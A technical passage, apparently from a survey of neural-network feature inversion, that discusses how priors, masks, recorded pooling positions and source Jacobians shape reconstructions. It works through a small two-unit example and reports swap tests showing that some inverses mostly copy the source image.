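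The second stage receives only the first stage's code, so it has no other information about the source. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) makes the general point with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory: if a picture depends on the source only through a recorded feature, it cannot contain more information about the source than the feature does. The second stage used what it had learned from other photographs to make the code's information easier to recognise. Some of the added detail will be correct, as green grass usually is, but its presence in the picture does not show that the feature recorded it.

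Reconstructing pictures from brain scans has the same problem. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, tested a method that predicts features from a person's brain activity and gives them to a diffusion model. They shuffled the brain data so that it no longer contained information about the pictures the person had seen. They still obtained convincing reconstructions by generating five images for each picture and keeping the one most similar to that picture.

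A realistic appearance is weak evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. In an illustrative calculation by Kamitani and Shirakawa, genuine reconstructions look realistic 95 per cent of the time and spurious ones 90 per cent. A genuine reconstruction is then only 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06 times as likely to look realistic as a spurious one.

A researcher can compare repeated samples from one feature as they would the results of several searches, provided they keep every sample. The feature does not determine the details that vary, but those that stay the same may come from either the feature or the prior. To separate the two, Neukirch and colleagues generated pairs of images with the same random noise, one from the original feature and one from a copy with one component weakened to a quarter of its strength. Any difference within a pair then comes from the altered component, though a heavily altered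 feature may be unlike any in the decoder's training data.

Re-encoding each sample shows whether it matches the feature. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) also did this repeatedly, decoding a feature, re-encoding the result and decoding again. Over several rounds, the images from the three-term decoder barely changed, while those from a decoder trained on pixel error quickly drifted away from the source. But re-encoding cannot expose details that the prior added if the feature ignores them, because they don't affect the match. If the feature is |x|, for example, both 2 and −2 match. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe reconstructions from features of the image network CLIP that looked quite different from the originals. Comparing CLIP features still picked out the right original from a pair about 75 per cent of the time, while the pixel correlation was close to chance.

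Changing the prior is the most direct way to see how much it contributes. In the two-unit network with the target (3, 0), if the three inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average preimage is about (2.20, 0.80, 1.39). If the inputs are instead equally likely to take any value between 0 and 4, it is (1.80, 1.20, 2.60). The first two inputs add up to 3 under both priors because the feature requires it. The third input nearly doubles, so its value came mostly from the prior. Under the normal prior, most samples would have a third input between about 0.7 and 2.1. A researcher who used only that prior might conclude that the feature determines the third input fairly closely, even though its value in the source (2, 1, 3) is well outside that range.

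Changing a real decoder's prior means training it on other images. An easier test is to keep the same decoder and replace the feature with random numbers, which shows what the decoder produces from its prior. *BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this as a baseline for reconstructions from brain scans. It also reduces the brain data from about 14,000 numbers per scan to 50, and one method still kept between 75 and 100 per cent of its original score, depending on the measure. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) describes the limiting case, where the output depends less and less on the signal and becomes a realistic but typical picture of the inferred class.

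### Why a prior cannot pick out the source among its equals

A prior can identify the source when it rules out every other input with the same feature. If only one natural photograph has a given feature and all the other matches are noise, a perfect prior over photographs returns the right one. The prior may not identify the source when several plausible inputs share the feature.

Any method that receives only the target feature and a general prior behaves the same way for all inputs that produce that feature. In the earlier example, let q(A), q(B) and q(C) be the probabilities that the method returns each of the three images. These probabilities are the same whichever image was the source, so the method succeeds with probability q(A) when the source is A, and likewise for B and C. The three success rates add up to at most 1, and once they reach that total, raising one means lowering another.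 Always returning A gives success rates of 100, 0 and 0 per cent for A, B and C, while sampling gives 70, 20 and 10.

A better prior can raise the overall success rate, but only up to the share of the most common preimage, which is 70 per cent here. If ten photographs share a feature and are equally common, no method of this kind can be right more than one time in ten on average. In the two-unit network, (2, 1, 3) and (0, 3, 3) have the same feature, so a prior that favours one of them favours it whichever was the source. Distinguishing them requires information about the particular source beyond the feature.

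## Tying the inverse to the input being explained

The extra information that ties an inverse to one input can be the input itself, its activations at other layers, partly hidden copies of it, or a record of how the network processed it. But the more of this information a method uses, the more its result can resemble the input because of that information rather than the feature.

### Staying close to the source

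The simplest tie adds a penalty for distance from the source input:

minimise over x: ‖f(x) − h‖² + μ ‖x − x_a‖²

Both terms are zero at the source and neither can be negative, so for any positive μ the source is the only best answer. In the two-unit network, which computes max(0, x1 + x2) and max(0, x2 − x3), the search returns the source, (2, 1, 3). It would return the same input for a feature map that turned every input into zeros. An ordinary search that starts at the source has the same problem, since it also returns the source unchanged.

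Nearness becomes useful when the search asks for something that the source lacks. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, start from a photograph and change it so that a chosen feature becomes stronger:

maximise over x: f_v(τ(x)) − λ ‖f_l(τ(x)) − f_l(τ(x_a))‖

f_v measures how strongly a layer's activations point in a chosen direction, which may correspond to one unit or one class score. f_l gives the activations at layer l, where the method measures the distance from the source. τ is a random crop with added noise. Each step averages over 16 such crops and applies each one to both images.

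Suppose we strengthen the first unit in the two-unit network, using a penalty of 0.5 times the squared distance between inputs to keep the arithmetic simple. The source moves from (2, 1, 3) to (3, 2, 3). The change of (1, 1, 0) shows that the unit responds equally to the first two inputs and ignores the third. The new input has feature (5, 0), so it is not a preimage, and we learn about the unit by comparing the new input with the source.

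In real networks the outcome depends on λ and on the layer l. With no penalty, the image drifts far from the photograph. When Hamblin and colleagues measured distance in pixels, they got faint patterns spread over the whole picture. Measuring it in a deep layer produced objects that were not in the photograph. Early layers worked best, concentrating the changes on details that were already there. In one example, a network had classified a barber shop as a truck, and strengthening the truck score made a wrinkled curtain look like the side of a truck.

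However, the size of the change can mislead. A photograph that already shows the feature at full strength hardly changes, while an unrelated one changes a lot. When Hamblin and colleagues strengthened the school-bus score of an iguana photograph, the picture gained bus-like details, even though "school bus" was among the classes that the photograph suppressed most. The same thing happens in the two-unit network, where the second unit's total is −2 at the source. Strengthening that total with a penalty weight of 0.25 gives (2, 3, 1), where the total is 2. The change shows what would switch the unit on, but the unit was off at the source.

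To address this, they lay an attribution map over the result. The map estimates how much each region of the photograph contributed to the feature, and it hides the changes in regions that contributed little. They scale the map using values from many photographs, so a photograph without the feature can end up with no relevant region.

They also tested whether explanations help people predict which of two new images will activate a feature strongly. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Participants scored 50.3 per cent with no explanation, 55.9 per cent with the dataset images that activate the feature most, and 58.4 per cent with accentuated images. Hamblin and colleagues report a significant advantage for accentuation, but each average has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 2.5-point lead over the dataset images is uncertain.

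### Matching more layers

A search can also match the source's activations at several layers, with a weight w_l for each:

minimise over x: Σ w_l ‖f_l(x) − f_l(x_a)‖²

Inputs that match at one layer also match at every later layer, so requiring a match at layers after the target rules out none of the inputs that match the target exactly. Requiring a match at an earlier layer does rule out some, but it makes the target feature redundant, because every input that matches the earlier layer also matches the target.

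In the two-unit network, the totals before ReLU are 3 and −2 at the source. Matching both requires x1 + x2 = 3 and x3 = x2 + 2, which shrinks the preimage set from a half-plane to a line. The search from (1, 0, 5) now ends at about (1.33, 1.67, 3.67) instead of (2, 1, 5). Its distance from the source falls from 2 to 1.15, although its first two inputs are now further from the source's.

For a linear map A, the distance can never grow. The end-point formula for gradient descent gives

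x_end − x_a = (I − A⁺A)(x0 − x_a)

The remaining error is the part of the initial error that lies in the null space of A. Each added layer adds rows to A, so the null space either shrinks or stays the same.

Adding an early layer to the objective helps the method recover the input but makes it poor at explaining a deep feature. Onoo and colleagues recovered photographs from the lower layers of VGG19 alone. With such a layer in the objective, the method would therefore return nearly the same photograph for every deep feature, including one that is all zeros. A small weight on the early layers gives the deep feature more influence, but the result then depends on a weight that the problem does not determine.

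### Searching over masked versions of the source

Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, restricted the search to copies of the source with some parts hidden. They first considered inverting the feature in the usual way and subtracting the result from the source, pixel by pixel, but that gave a noisy map. Instead, they mix the source with a background image p:

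Φ(x_a, m) = x_a ⊙ m + p ⊙ (1 − m)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the source and 0 replaces it with the background. The search looks for the mask that minimises

‖f(Φ(x_a, m)) − h‖² + α × (the average of m)

A mask of ones matches the feature perfectly. The second term therefore penalizes the mask's area, which pushes the search to hide everything not needed for the match.

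For the source (2, 1, 3) and a background of zeros, the candidates have the form (2m1, m2, 3m3). Matching the first unit requires 2m1 + m2 = 3, so m1 and m2 must both be 1. The second unit then stays off if 3m3 is at least 1. As the area penalty shrinks towards zero, the best mask approaches (1, 1, 1/3), and the masked input approaches (2, 1, 1). Part of the third input stays visible because hiding it completely would switch the second unit on. With α = 0.1, the mask is about (1, 0.98, 0.32).

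The mask also depends on the background. If p is (1, 1, 1), the best mask approaches (1, 0, 0). The masked input is still (2, 1, 1), but someone reading the mask would conclude that only the first input matters. The mask could hide the second input because the background had the same value there. For photographs, Du and colleagues considered a uniform average colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the source as backgrounds, and chose the blurred copy. With that background, a low mask value means that the feature does not need sharp detail at that place, though it may still need the colour or broad shape, which the blur preserves.

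Masks chosen freely tended to be scattered patches, so they built the mask from the network's own activations. With VGG-19, they matched the last pooling layer and made the mask a weighted sum of the 512 channels of the convolutional layer just before it. A channel is the grid of values that one set of the network's weights produces across the picture. They rescaled the sum to run from 0 to 1 and enlarged it from 14 by 14 to the size of the photograph. The search then has to find 512 weights for the sum instead of 50,176 mask values, one per pixel.

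They also replaced the area penalty with one on the size of the weights. But multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the rescaled mask unchanged, so the new penalty doesn't directly limit the mask's area. The masks look clean partly because they can take only the shapes that combinations of these channels allow.

The mask marks everything that the layer preserves. For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, it covered both animals. To explain one class c, Du and colleagues continue from this mask with a different objective:

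minimise: −f_c(Φ(x_a, m)) + λ f_c(Φ(x_a, 1 − m)) + a penalty on the weights

Here f_c is the network's probability for class c. The first term rewards a masked picture that the network assigns to the class, and the second penalises evidence for the class in the hidden part. The resulting masks separated the elephant from the zebra, although the network had given "zebra" a probability of only 0.2 per cent. This second stage omits the feature mismatch, so the final mask explains the class score and need not preserve the feature.

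They drew a box around the highlighted region in about 48,000 labelled photographs and counted an error when its overlap with the true object's box was half or less of the total area the two boxes covered. The error rate was 38.2 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent for a plain gradient map, 43.2 per cent for an earlier method that optimises a mask directly, and 36.9 per cent for a network trained specifically to produce masks. The error depended heavily on the choice of channels, rising to 54.0 per cent when the mask was built from the fourth pooling layer instead.

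In another test, a method scored a hit if the brightest point of its map fell on an object of the right class. Du and colleagues' method had a hit rate of 54.7 per cent, compared with 55.0 per cent for Grad-CAM, a standard attribution method, and 48.3 per cent for always choosing the centre of the picture. They also tested the first stage alone on 5,000 photographs with a prominent object, and it did slightly better than two of six methods designed to find such objects.

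These scores are higher when the mask matches where people say the object is. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a mask that correctly showed the water would be marked wrong. The masked picture also reveals little about what the feature records at each place, because every visible detail comes from the photograph. It would show a dog in its true colours even if the feature ignored colour.

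### Reusing pooling positions

A method can also keep a record of what the network did to the source and use it on the way back. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this for max pooling with a technique called a deconvolutional network:

1. Run the network on a photograph and record which position held the largest number in each pooling window.
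2. Choose one activation and set all others in its layer to zero.
3. Undo each pooling step by putting the value back at the recorded position, with zeros elsewhere in the window.
4. Replace negative values with zero.
5. Pass the result back through the layer's weights, so that each value spreads over the inputs it came from in proportion to their weights.
6. Repeat the last three steps for each earlier layer until the pixels.

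For the window 1, 5, 2, 0, the network passes on only the 5. The recorded position lets the backward pass return 0, 5, 0, 0, which loses the 1 and the 2 but puts the 5 in the right place.

Because the positions are specific to the photograph, the result looks like a small piece of it, and the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out. Zeiler and Fergus applied the method to the nine strongest activations of each feature they examined. For one feature, the nine photographs had little in common, and the projections showed that the feature responded to grass in the background.

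The positions can contain a great deal of information about the source. The first pooling layer of VGG19 has 802,816 windows of four numbers each, and recording which of the four is largest takes 2 bits per window. The total is about 1.6 million bits, more than the 1.2 million in the photograph. The positions are not independent, so they contain less information than this, but they could still account for much of what a reconstruction shows.

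*Stacked What-Where Auto-encoders* (2015) calls the largest value the "what" and its position the "where", and gives both to a decoder. An auto-encoder is a network trained to compress its input into a short code and rebuild the input from that code. *A Deep Convolutional Auto-Encoder with Pooling* (2017) compares several auto-encoders. The one that also passed the positions to its decoder rebuilt handwritten digits almost perfectly, but its code was the worst at separating one digit from another. One explanation is that the images are nearly black and white, so the decoder could draw a digit by writing 1 at the recorded positions, whatever the code contained.

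Two comparisons help measure how much the positions contribute. The first is between max pooling and average pooling. In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), backward projections through max pooling showed many of the photograph's edges, while those through average pooling showed no discernible structure, likely because average pooling has no positions to record. The second comparison decodes the same feature with the recorded positions and with fixed ones. *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification* (2016) does this for each of five pooling layers in an image classifier.

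Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, point out that the recorded positions condition the deconvolutional network on one image, so it does not directly show what the network being explained has learned. It also failed to produce sharp, recognisable pictures for the higher layers of a network they built without max pooling. Their variant, guided backpropagation, worked well there. It replaces the pooling positions with a record of which units were active for the photograph, passes the signal back only through those units, and discards negative values.

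Ordinary back-propagation already uses both kinds of record. For a network built from weighted sums, ReLU and max pooling, the Jacobian at the source depends on which units were active and which positions held the maximum in each pool. This information can resolve an ambiguity that the feature leaves open. For example, f(x) = |x| maps both 2 and −2 to the feature 2. The derivative is 1 at x = 2 and −1 at x = −2, so multiplying the feature by the derivative at the source recovers the source in both cases. The sign comes from the derivative, because the feature does not contain it.

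### From a backward signal to an estimate

Shu's method uses the source's Jacobians at every step from the target feature to the input. In one step, from a later activation u back to an earlier activation v, back-propagation computes Jᵀu, where J is the Jacobian of the operations between them at the source. This result follows the source's own path through the network, but it is not an estimate of v. Along a direction with singular value σ, the forward step multiplies by σ and the backward step multiplies by σ again, whereas recovering v would require dividing by σ. Jᵀu therefore exaggerates directions that the network amplifies and nearly erases the weak ones.

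In the two-unit network, the rows of J at the source (2, 1, 3) are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The feature (3, 0) gives the backward signal (3, 3, 0), whose first two entries add up to 6 instead of 3. The pseudoinverse corrects the scale and gives (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The pseudoinverse splits the total of 3 evenly, which is a poor guess if the first input usually varies much more than the second. The Wiener estimator takes this into account. Let v be the earlier activation, measured from its average, and let Σ be its covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Write the later activation as

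u = Jv + n

where n is whatever the linear approximation leaves out. Nothing in the network is random, but we can treat n as noise that is uncorrelated with v and has covariance N. We want the matrix A for which Au is the best linear estimate of v, meaning that it minimises the average of ‖Au − v‖². Writing E for the average and setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives

A E[uuᵀ] = E[vuᵀ]

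Substituting u = Jv + n, the terms that multiply v by n average to zero, so

E[vuᵀ] = ΣJᵀ

E[uuᵀ] = JΣJᵀ + N

and therefore

A = ΣJᵀ(JΣJᵀ + N)⁻¹

The inverse matrix first rescales the later activation when the formula is applied to u. Jᵀ then carries the result backward, and Σ gives more weight to the numbers that usually vary more. Back-propagation only multiplies by Jᵀ. If Σ is the identity, N is zero and the rows of J are independent, the formula reduces to the pseudoinverse.

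In the worked example, suppose the three inputs average zero, vary independently and have variances 4, 1 and 1. We leave out the inactive unit, whose row of J is zero, and set the noise to zero. Then ΣJᵀ is (4, 1, 0) and JΣJᵀ is 4 + 1 = 5, so the estimate is 3 × (4, 1, 0) / 5 = (2.4, 0.6, 0). The first input gets four fifths of the total because it accounts for four fifths of the active unit's variance. With a noise variance of 1, the divisor becomes 6 and the estimate shrinks to (2, 0.5, 0).

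The covariances also add a prior. If the first and third inputs have a covariance of 1, the noise-free estimate becomes (2.4, 0.6, 0.6). No active unit depends on the third input, so its value of 0.6 comes entirely from its covariance with the first.

The table compares these results, and adds a second source with the same feature, (1, 2, 4).

| Method | Result for source (2, 1, 3) | Result for source (1, 2, 4) | Feature of the result |
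|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest match to the source | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 2, 4) | (3, 0) |
| Mask towards zero | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Backward signal | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 3, 0) | (6, 3) |
| Pseudoinverse | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | (3, 1.5) |
| Noise-free Wiener estimate | (2.4, 0.6, 0) | (2.4, 0.6, 0) | (3, 0.6) |

The pseudoinverse and the Wiener estimate reproduce the first unit's value of 3 but not the second unit's 0, so neither is a preimage. The Jacobian at the source has a row of zeros for the second unit, which amounts to assuming that the unit stays off. The unit was off because the source's third input was large. Both estimates set that input to 0, which switches the unit on.

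The last three methods also give the same answer for both sources. In a single ReLU layer, a positive value in the feature means a unit was active, so the Jacobian adds no information beyond the feature (except when a total is exactly zero). In a deeper network, different patterns of active units in the earlier layers can produce the same feature, as with |x|, and the Jacobian can then differ between two sources.

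### Fitting the corrections and chaining them

Using the Wiener formula directly would require suitable covariance matrices for each input at every stage, which is impractical in a large network. Shu instead fits the corrections once for a trained network, and then applies them to new inputs. The researcher first picks a series of stages between the input and the target, such as the ends of ResNet18's blocks. For each pair of neighbouring stages, the fitting works as follows:

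1. Run 4,096 photographs through the network, recording the earlier activation v and the later activation u for each.
2. Compute the backward signal r = Jᵀu / C for each photograph, using its own Jacobian. C is the number of channels in u.
3. Fit a linear map G that predicts v from r, by least squares with a small penalty on large weights.
4. Use G to get a first estimate of v, carry it forward with the same photograph's Jacobian, and subtract the result from u. The difference is the forward error.
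5. Carry the forward error backward with Jᵀ, and fit a second linear map D that predicts from it what the first estimate got wrong.

To explain a new input, the method runs the network on it, keeps the selected part of the target feature, and sets the rest to zero. It then uses G and D to estimate the activation one stage earlier, and repeats this step from each new estimate until it reaches the pixels. The input's true intermediate activations determine the Jacobians, but the method never uses them as the values to invert.

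The two-unit network shows why one map is not enough for every input. The map G, which multiplies the three inputs by 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, turns the backward signal (3, 3, 0) into the Wiener estimate (2.4, 0.6, 0). We omit the division by C, which only changes the scale. The input (2, 4, 1) also activates both units, but its feature is (6, 3) and its backward signal is (6, 9, −3). For this input, G gives (4.8, 1.8, −0.6), while the Wiener formula with the input's Jacobian gives (4, 2, −1).

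Carrying the first estimate forward gives (6.6, 2.4), so the forward error is (−0.6, 0.6). Carrying this error backward gives (−0.6, 0, −0.6). If D uses the same three multipliers as G, it adds (−0.48, 0, −0.12) to the estimate, giving (4.32, 1.8, −0.72), which is about half as far from the Wiener answer as before. The second map helps because the forward error depends on this input's Jacobian, whereas G is the same for every input.

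G and D cannot be completely general, because a map between all 25,088 numbers in a stage with 512 channels on a 7 by 7 grid would have about 629 million weights. Shu applies a Fourier transform, which splits each channel's grid into patterns that vary slowly or rapidly across the picture. A separate matrix then mixes the 512 channels at each frequency, without mixing different frequencies. This reduces the count to about 7.3 million complex weights.

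Neither map adds a constant, so a target feature of zeros always gives a blank result. The maps can still add structure learned from the 4,096 photographs when they receive a nonzero signal. They work only for the network on which they were fitted, so the same network with different weights needs new maps.

### How closely the results resemble their sources

Shu tested the method on nine image networks, using 1,024 photographs that were not used in the fitting and a target near the end of each network. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the pixels of the result and those of the source.

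| Network | With G only | With G and D |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.901 | 0.938 |
| ResNet50 | 0.889 | 0.931 |
| RegNetY-1.6GF | 0.872 | 0.914 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.734 | 0.845 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.781 | 0.833 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.751 | 0.824 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.659 | 0.796 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.312 | 0.702 |
| Swin-T | 0.178 | 0.504 |

The second map made the largest difference in the last two networks, which are vision transformers. This fits the reason for adding it, because attention, which transformers use to combine information from different patches, makes the Jacobian vary strongly from one input to another. But the networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that attention is the cause.

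A single average also doesn't show which parts of the picture are recovered. For ViT-B/32, the similarity was 0.789 for broad light and dark areas but only 0.248 for fine detail. Swin-T scored higher on fine detail (0.614) than on broad areas (0.484).

Shu also tried simpler versions on ResNet18. The raw backward signal had a similarity of 0.0002 to the source, and a single map fitted directly from the target to the pixels reached 0.072. Keeping the chain of stages but preventing the maps from mixing channels gave 0.253, and using the same matrix at every frequency gave 0.271. Most of the similarity therefore comes from the corrections at each stage, which need enough data to fit. Reducing the number of fitting photographs from 4,096 to 512 lowered the similarity for ViT-B/32 from 0.702 to 0.129.

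On the 16 photographs that Shu also used for plain preimage search, the method reached 0.939, against 0.035 for the search. Once the maps existed, the method took about 0.14 seconds per photograph, compared with 24 for the search. But Shu says the comparison is not strictly matched, because only one of the two methods uses the source's Jacobians. The gap therefore doesn't show that the method is better at extracting what the feature contains.

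The results also match the target feature much less closely than the search's results do. For ResNet18, their features had a cosine similarity of 0.652 to the target, compared with 0.958 for the search. For ViT-B/32, the similarity was 0.248, an angle of about 76 degrees. Part of this mismatch builds up along the chain. As a diagnostic, Shu replaced the estimated later activation at each step with the true one, and the similarity rose to 0.757 for ResNet18 and 0.729 for ViT-B/32. Even then, the inverses did not match the target closely, and neither does the Wiener estimate in the two-unit network.

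Selecting only part of a feature changes the result to some extent. Shu inverted each of the 49 patch positions of ViT-B/32 separately. At the second layer, 42 per cent of the result's total magnitude fell inside the selected patch, compared with 6.5 per cent at the fourteenth. An even spread would put 2 per cent there. The wide spread at the fourteenth layer is plausible because deep patch features draw on the whole picture. The concentration at the second layer shows that the method can single out one part of an input.

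Other selections are harder to interpret. For ResNet50, Shu separately inverted four channels from the end of the network, each with 49 numbers. The results had similarities of 0.825, 0.598, 0.924 and 0.920 to the entire source photograph, compared with 0.931 for all 2,048 channels together. Forty-nine numbers seem unlikely to determine so much of a photograph, so the source's Jacobians and the fitted maps probably supplied most of the resemblance. This would fit Shu's finding that combining one photograph's ResNet18 feature with another's Jacobians gives a picture resembling the second photograph.

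## Testing whether the inverse shows the feature or copies the input

When a method uses the source input, its result can resemble that input whatever the selected feature contains. Most of the useful tests for this copying change either the feature or the source and hold the other fixed. Repeating the inversion from other starting points does not expose the copying, because a method such as Shu's has no random start and returns the same picture every time.

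### How the source reaches the picture

Shu's method uses the source photograph only to compute the target feature and the Jacobians, but the Jacobians contain a great deal of information about the photograph.

Consider a network of weighted sums and ReLU in which no unit adds a constant to its total. For a given input, ReLU multiplies each total by 1 if it is positive and by 0 otherwise. If M₁ and M₂ are diagonal matrices of these ones and zeros, two layers compute

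h = M₂W₂M₁W₁x

The product M₂W₂M₁W₁ is also the Jacobian at x, so h = J(x)x. Max pooling fits the same formula because it also multiplies by a matrix of ones and zeros, which picks one number from each window. In the two-unit network, multiplying the Jacobian at (2, 1, 3) by that input gives the feature (3, 0).

The ones and zeros depend on the input. The first layer of VGG19 has 3.2 million units, so its pattern of active units can hold up to 3.2 million bits, while the photograph takes up 1.2 million. In a network without constants, doubling every input doubles every total and changes no sign, so the pattern does not record overall scale. Apart from scale, the pattern may come close to identifying the photograph. If units do add constants, the formula becomes h = J(x)x + b(x), where b(x) also depends on the pattern.

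### Sending one photograph's feature through another's Jacobians

A swap test takes the feature from one input, A, and the Jacobians from another, B. For f(x) = |x|, with A = 2 and B = −5, the feature at A is 2 and the derivative at B is −1. The swapped inverse is therefore −2, which gets its size from A and its sign from B.

On ResNet18, the output came almost entirely from the photograph that supplied the Jacobians. When Shu sent photograph A's feature back through photograph B's Jacobians, the output had a cosine similarity of 0.939 to B and 0.034 to A. Sending B's feature through A's Jacobians gave 0.939 to A and 0.032 to B. For three networks, Shu also replaced the features of 512 photographs with those of other photographs and kept the original Jacobians.

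| Network | Own feature: similarity to the source | Other feature: similarity to the photograph behind the Jacobians | Other feature: similarity to the photograph behind the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.023 |
| Swin-T | 0.389 | 0.349 | 0.031 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.692 | 0.100 | 0.249 |

With ResNet18, using the wrong photograph's feature made no measurable difference to the resemblance. The pattern was similar but weaker with Swin-T, whose outputs in the direct swap between pairs had a similarity of about 0.55 to the photograph used to compute the Jacobians. The feature mattered much more with ViT-B/32, where using the wrong one destroyed most of the resemblance, and what remained leaned towards the photograph the feature came from.

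Shu also reports a "source shuffle" in which the ViT-B/32 result followed the new source, with a similarity of 0.692. This score matches, to four digits, the score for a photograph with its own feature and its own Jacobians. The shuffle therefore probably replaced the feature along with the Jacobians. If so, it does not show which of them determines the picture.

In another experiment on ResNet18, Shu kept A's feature fixed and gradually moved the point where the method computes the Jacobians from A to B, for 128 pairs of photographs. The output's similarity to A fell from 0.940 to 0.002 while its similarity to B rose to 0.940, and the two curves crossed almost exactly halfway. At every step, the output had a similarity of at least 0.925 to the blend of the two photographs where the method computed the Jacobians.

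The ResNet18 output also hardly depended on the feature's exact values. Adding noise of up to a tenth of the feature's size gave an output whose cosine similarity to the original output was above 0.99999998. This alone would not be a concern, because a good estimator should suppress noise, but the output also hardly changed in the swap, which used the feature of a completely different photograph. ViT-B/32 again behaved differently, and removing half of its feature's channels lowered the similarity to the source from 0.709 to 0.298.

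GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, falls between these cases. For this model, the inverse is a list of numbers for each token of the text. For 24 pairs of short texts, A and B, Shu took the output of the sixth attention layer at the last token of A and sent it back through B's Jacobians. The result was more similar to the ordinary inverse for B (0.496) than to the one for A (0.189).

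### Is the source part of the answer?

Shu argues that an inverse should behave this way, because the source's Jacobians supply information that the feature lacks, such as the sign in the |x| example. The feature then modifies what travels back along the source's path.

A sceptic can answer that the ResNet18 picture shows mostly the source. The researcher wanted to know what the feature took from photograph A, but the feature of any other photograph would have produced almost the same picture. The feature may still set overall brightness and contrast, which cosine similarity ignores, but it seems to have very little influence on which shapes appear.

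Shu gives several reasons to think the method does not simply copy the source. One is that a target feature of zeros produces a blank output. This must happen because the method adds no constants, so for a given source and selection the inverse is one matrix times the feature. But a blank output for zeros does not rule out copying. A method that multiplied the source photograph by the sum of the feature's values would also pass this test, yet it would return a copy of the photograph for every feature whose values do not add up to zero.

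The two-unit network shows how little the feature may contribute. At the source (2, 1, 3), the noise-free Wiener estimate for the target (3, 0) was (2.4, 0.6, 0). With the same Jacobian, the target (6, 0) doubles the estimate to (4.8, 1.2, 0). The target (3, 5) gives (2.4, 0.6, 0) again because the inactive unit's row is zero, so the 5 has no effect. Changing the target at this source therefore only scales the estimate.

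Shu also notes that the fitted maps fail on a network with different weights. Two ResNet18 networks gave similarities of 0.939 and 0.884 with their own maps, but 0.017 and −0.075 with each other's. This rules out a general-purpose image decoder that ignores the network, but not copying, because maps that read the photograph out of the Jacobians would also have to fit a particular network's weights.

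For ConvNeXt-B, whose outputs sometimes look nothing like the source, Shu checked whether the estimated activations at successive stages were consistent with the source's Jacobians. Among the quarter of bird photographs whose outputs had the lowest pixel similarity to the source, the error was 0.433 with the source's own Jacobians and 0.719 with another photograph's. But the method had used the source's Jacobians to compute those activations, so a better fit was expected. The test shows that the method follows the source's path, but it doesn't measure how much the feature adds, which is the point in dispute.

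Different channels give different pictures, which is the best evidence against plain copying. Exact copies would have a similarity of 1, but the average similarity between the pictures across three channels was 0.497 for ResNet18, 0.230 for ViT-B/32 and 0.099 for Swin-T.

However, different channels use different parts of the Jacobian, so their pictures may show different aspects of the source even if the channels' values hardly matter. Some channels also give similar pictures. Two of the four ResNet50 channels that Shu inverted separately gave pictures within about 23 degrees of the source, so the two are at most 46 degrees apart, a similarity of at least 0.70. To separate the effect of the values from that of the Jacobian, a researcher could select the same channel twice, once with its own values and once with the values from another photograph.

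### Earlier visualisations with the same problem

Researchers had already met this problem with the deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus, which reuses pooling positions, and with guided backpropagation, which reuses the pattern of active units and discards negative values in the backward pass. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the recorded positions and patterns from one photograph and changed only the unit to visualise. They visualised the most active unit, then another unit picked at random, then a random positive mixture of all units. The pictures barely differed, especially for deep layers, so they concluded that such pictures are poor descriptions of individual units.

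They also explained why the pictures had seemed informative. Zeiler and Fergus had chosen the photographs that activated a unit most, so the photographs alone already gave some evidence of what the unit responded to. The backward pass then emphasised parts of those photographs.

To measure how much information the records contain, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained decoders that received them together with the network's output. Using both the pooling positions and the pattern of active units gave a 15 per cent lower error than using the positions alone, and 46 per cent lower than using the pattern alone. They compare the records to the phase of a Fourier transform, which determines where each wave in a picture has its peaks. A photograph's outlines are still recognisable when its phases are kept but the strengths of its waves are randomised.

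Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input itself in a convolutional network with one hidden layer, many filters and random weights. Let y be one patch of the image, and split each filter's weights into a part along y and a part perpendicular to it. A unit is active only if the part along y is positive. Averaging over the active units cancels the perpendicular parts, leaving an average that points in the direction of y. Guided backpropagation adds up the active units' weights, each multiplied by a positive number, so it restores every patch whichever class the researcher chose.

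Ordinary back-propagation keeps the negative multipliers as well, so in the random network positive and negative terms cancel, leaving noise. The deconvolutional network also produced noise until Nie and colleagues added max pooling, whose recorded positions usually belong to active units. Small patches help too, because the average settles with fewer filters when each patch contains fewer numbers. A network whose units each took the whole image as input produced a worse picture with 70,000 units than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

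The theorem covers random weights, so they also tested a trained VGG-16. For 10,000 photographs, they compared the pictures for two randomly chosen classes. The ordinary gradient's pictures differed much more between classes than those from the other two methods. They then altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient picture changed a lot, while the other two stayed almost the same. Training had some effect, since the trained convolutional layers filtered out patches without edges, but the later layers made almost no difference.

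Shu's method uses the true Jacobians, including negative values, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But the theorem does show that a pattern of active units can be enough to rebuild an image.

### Randomising the weights

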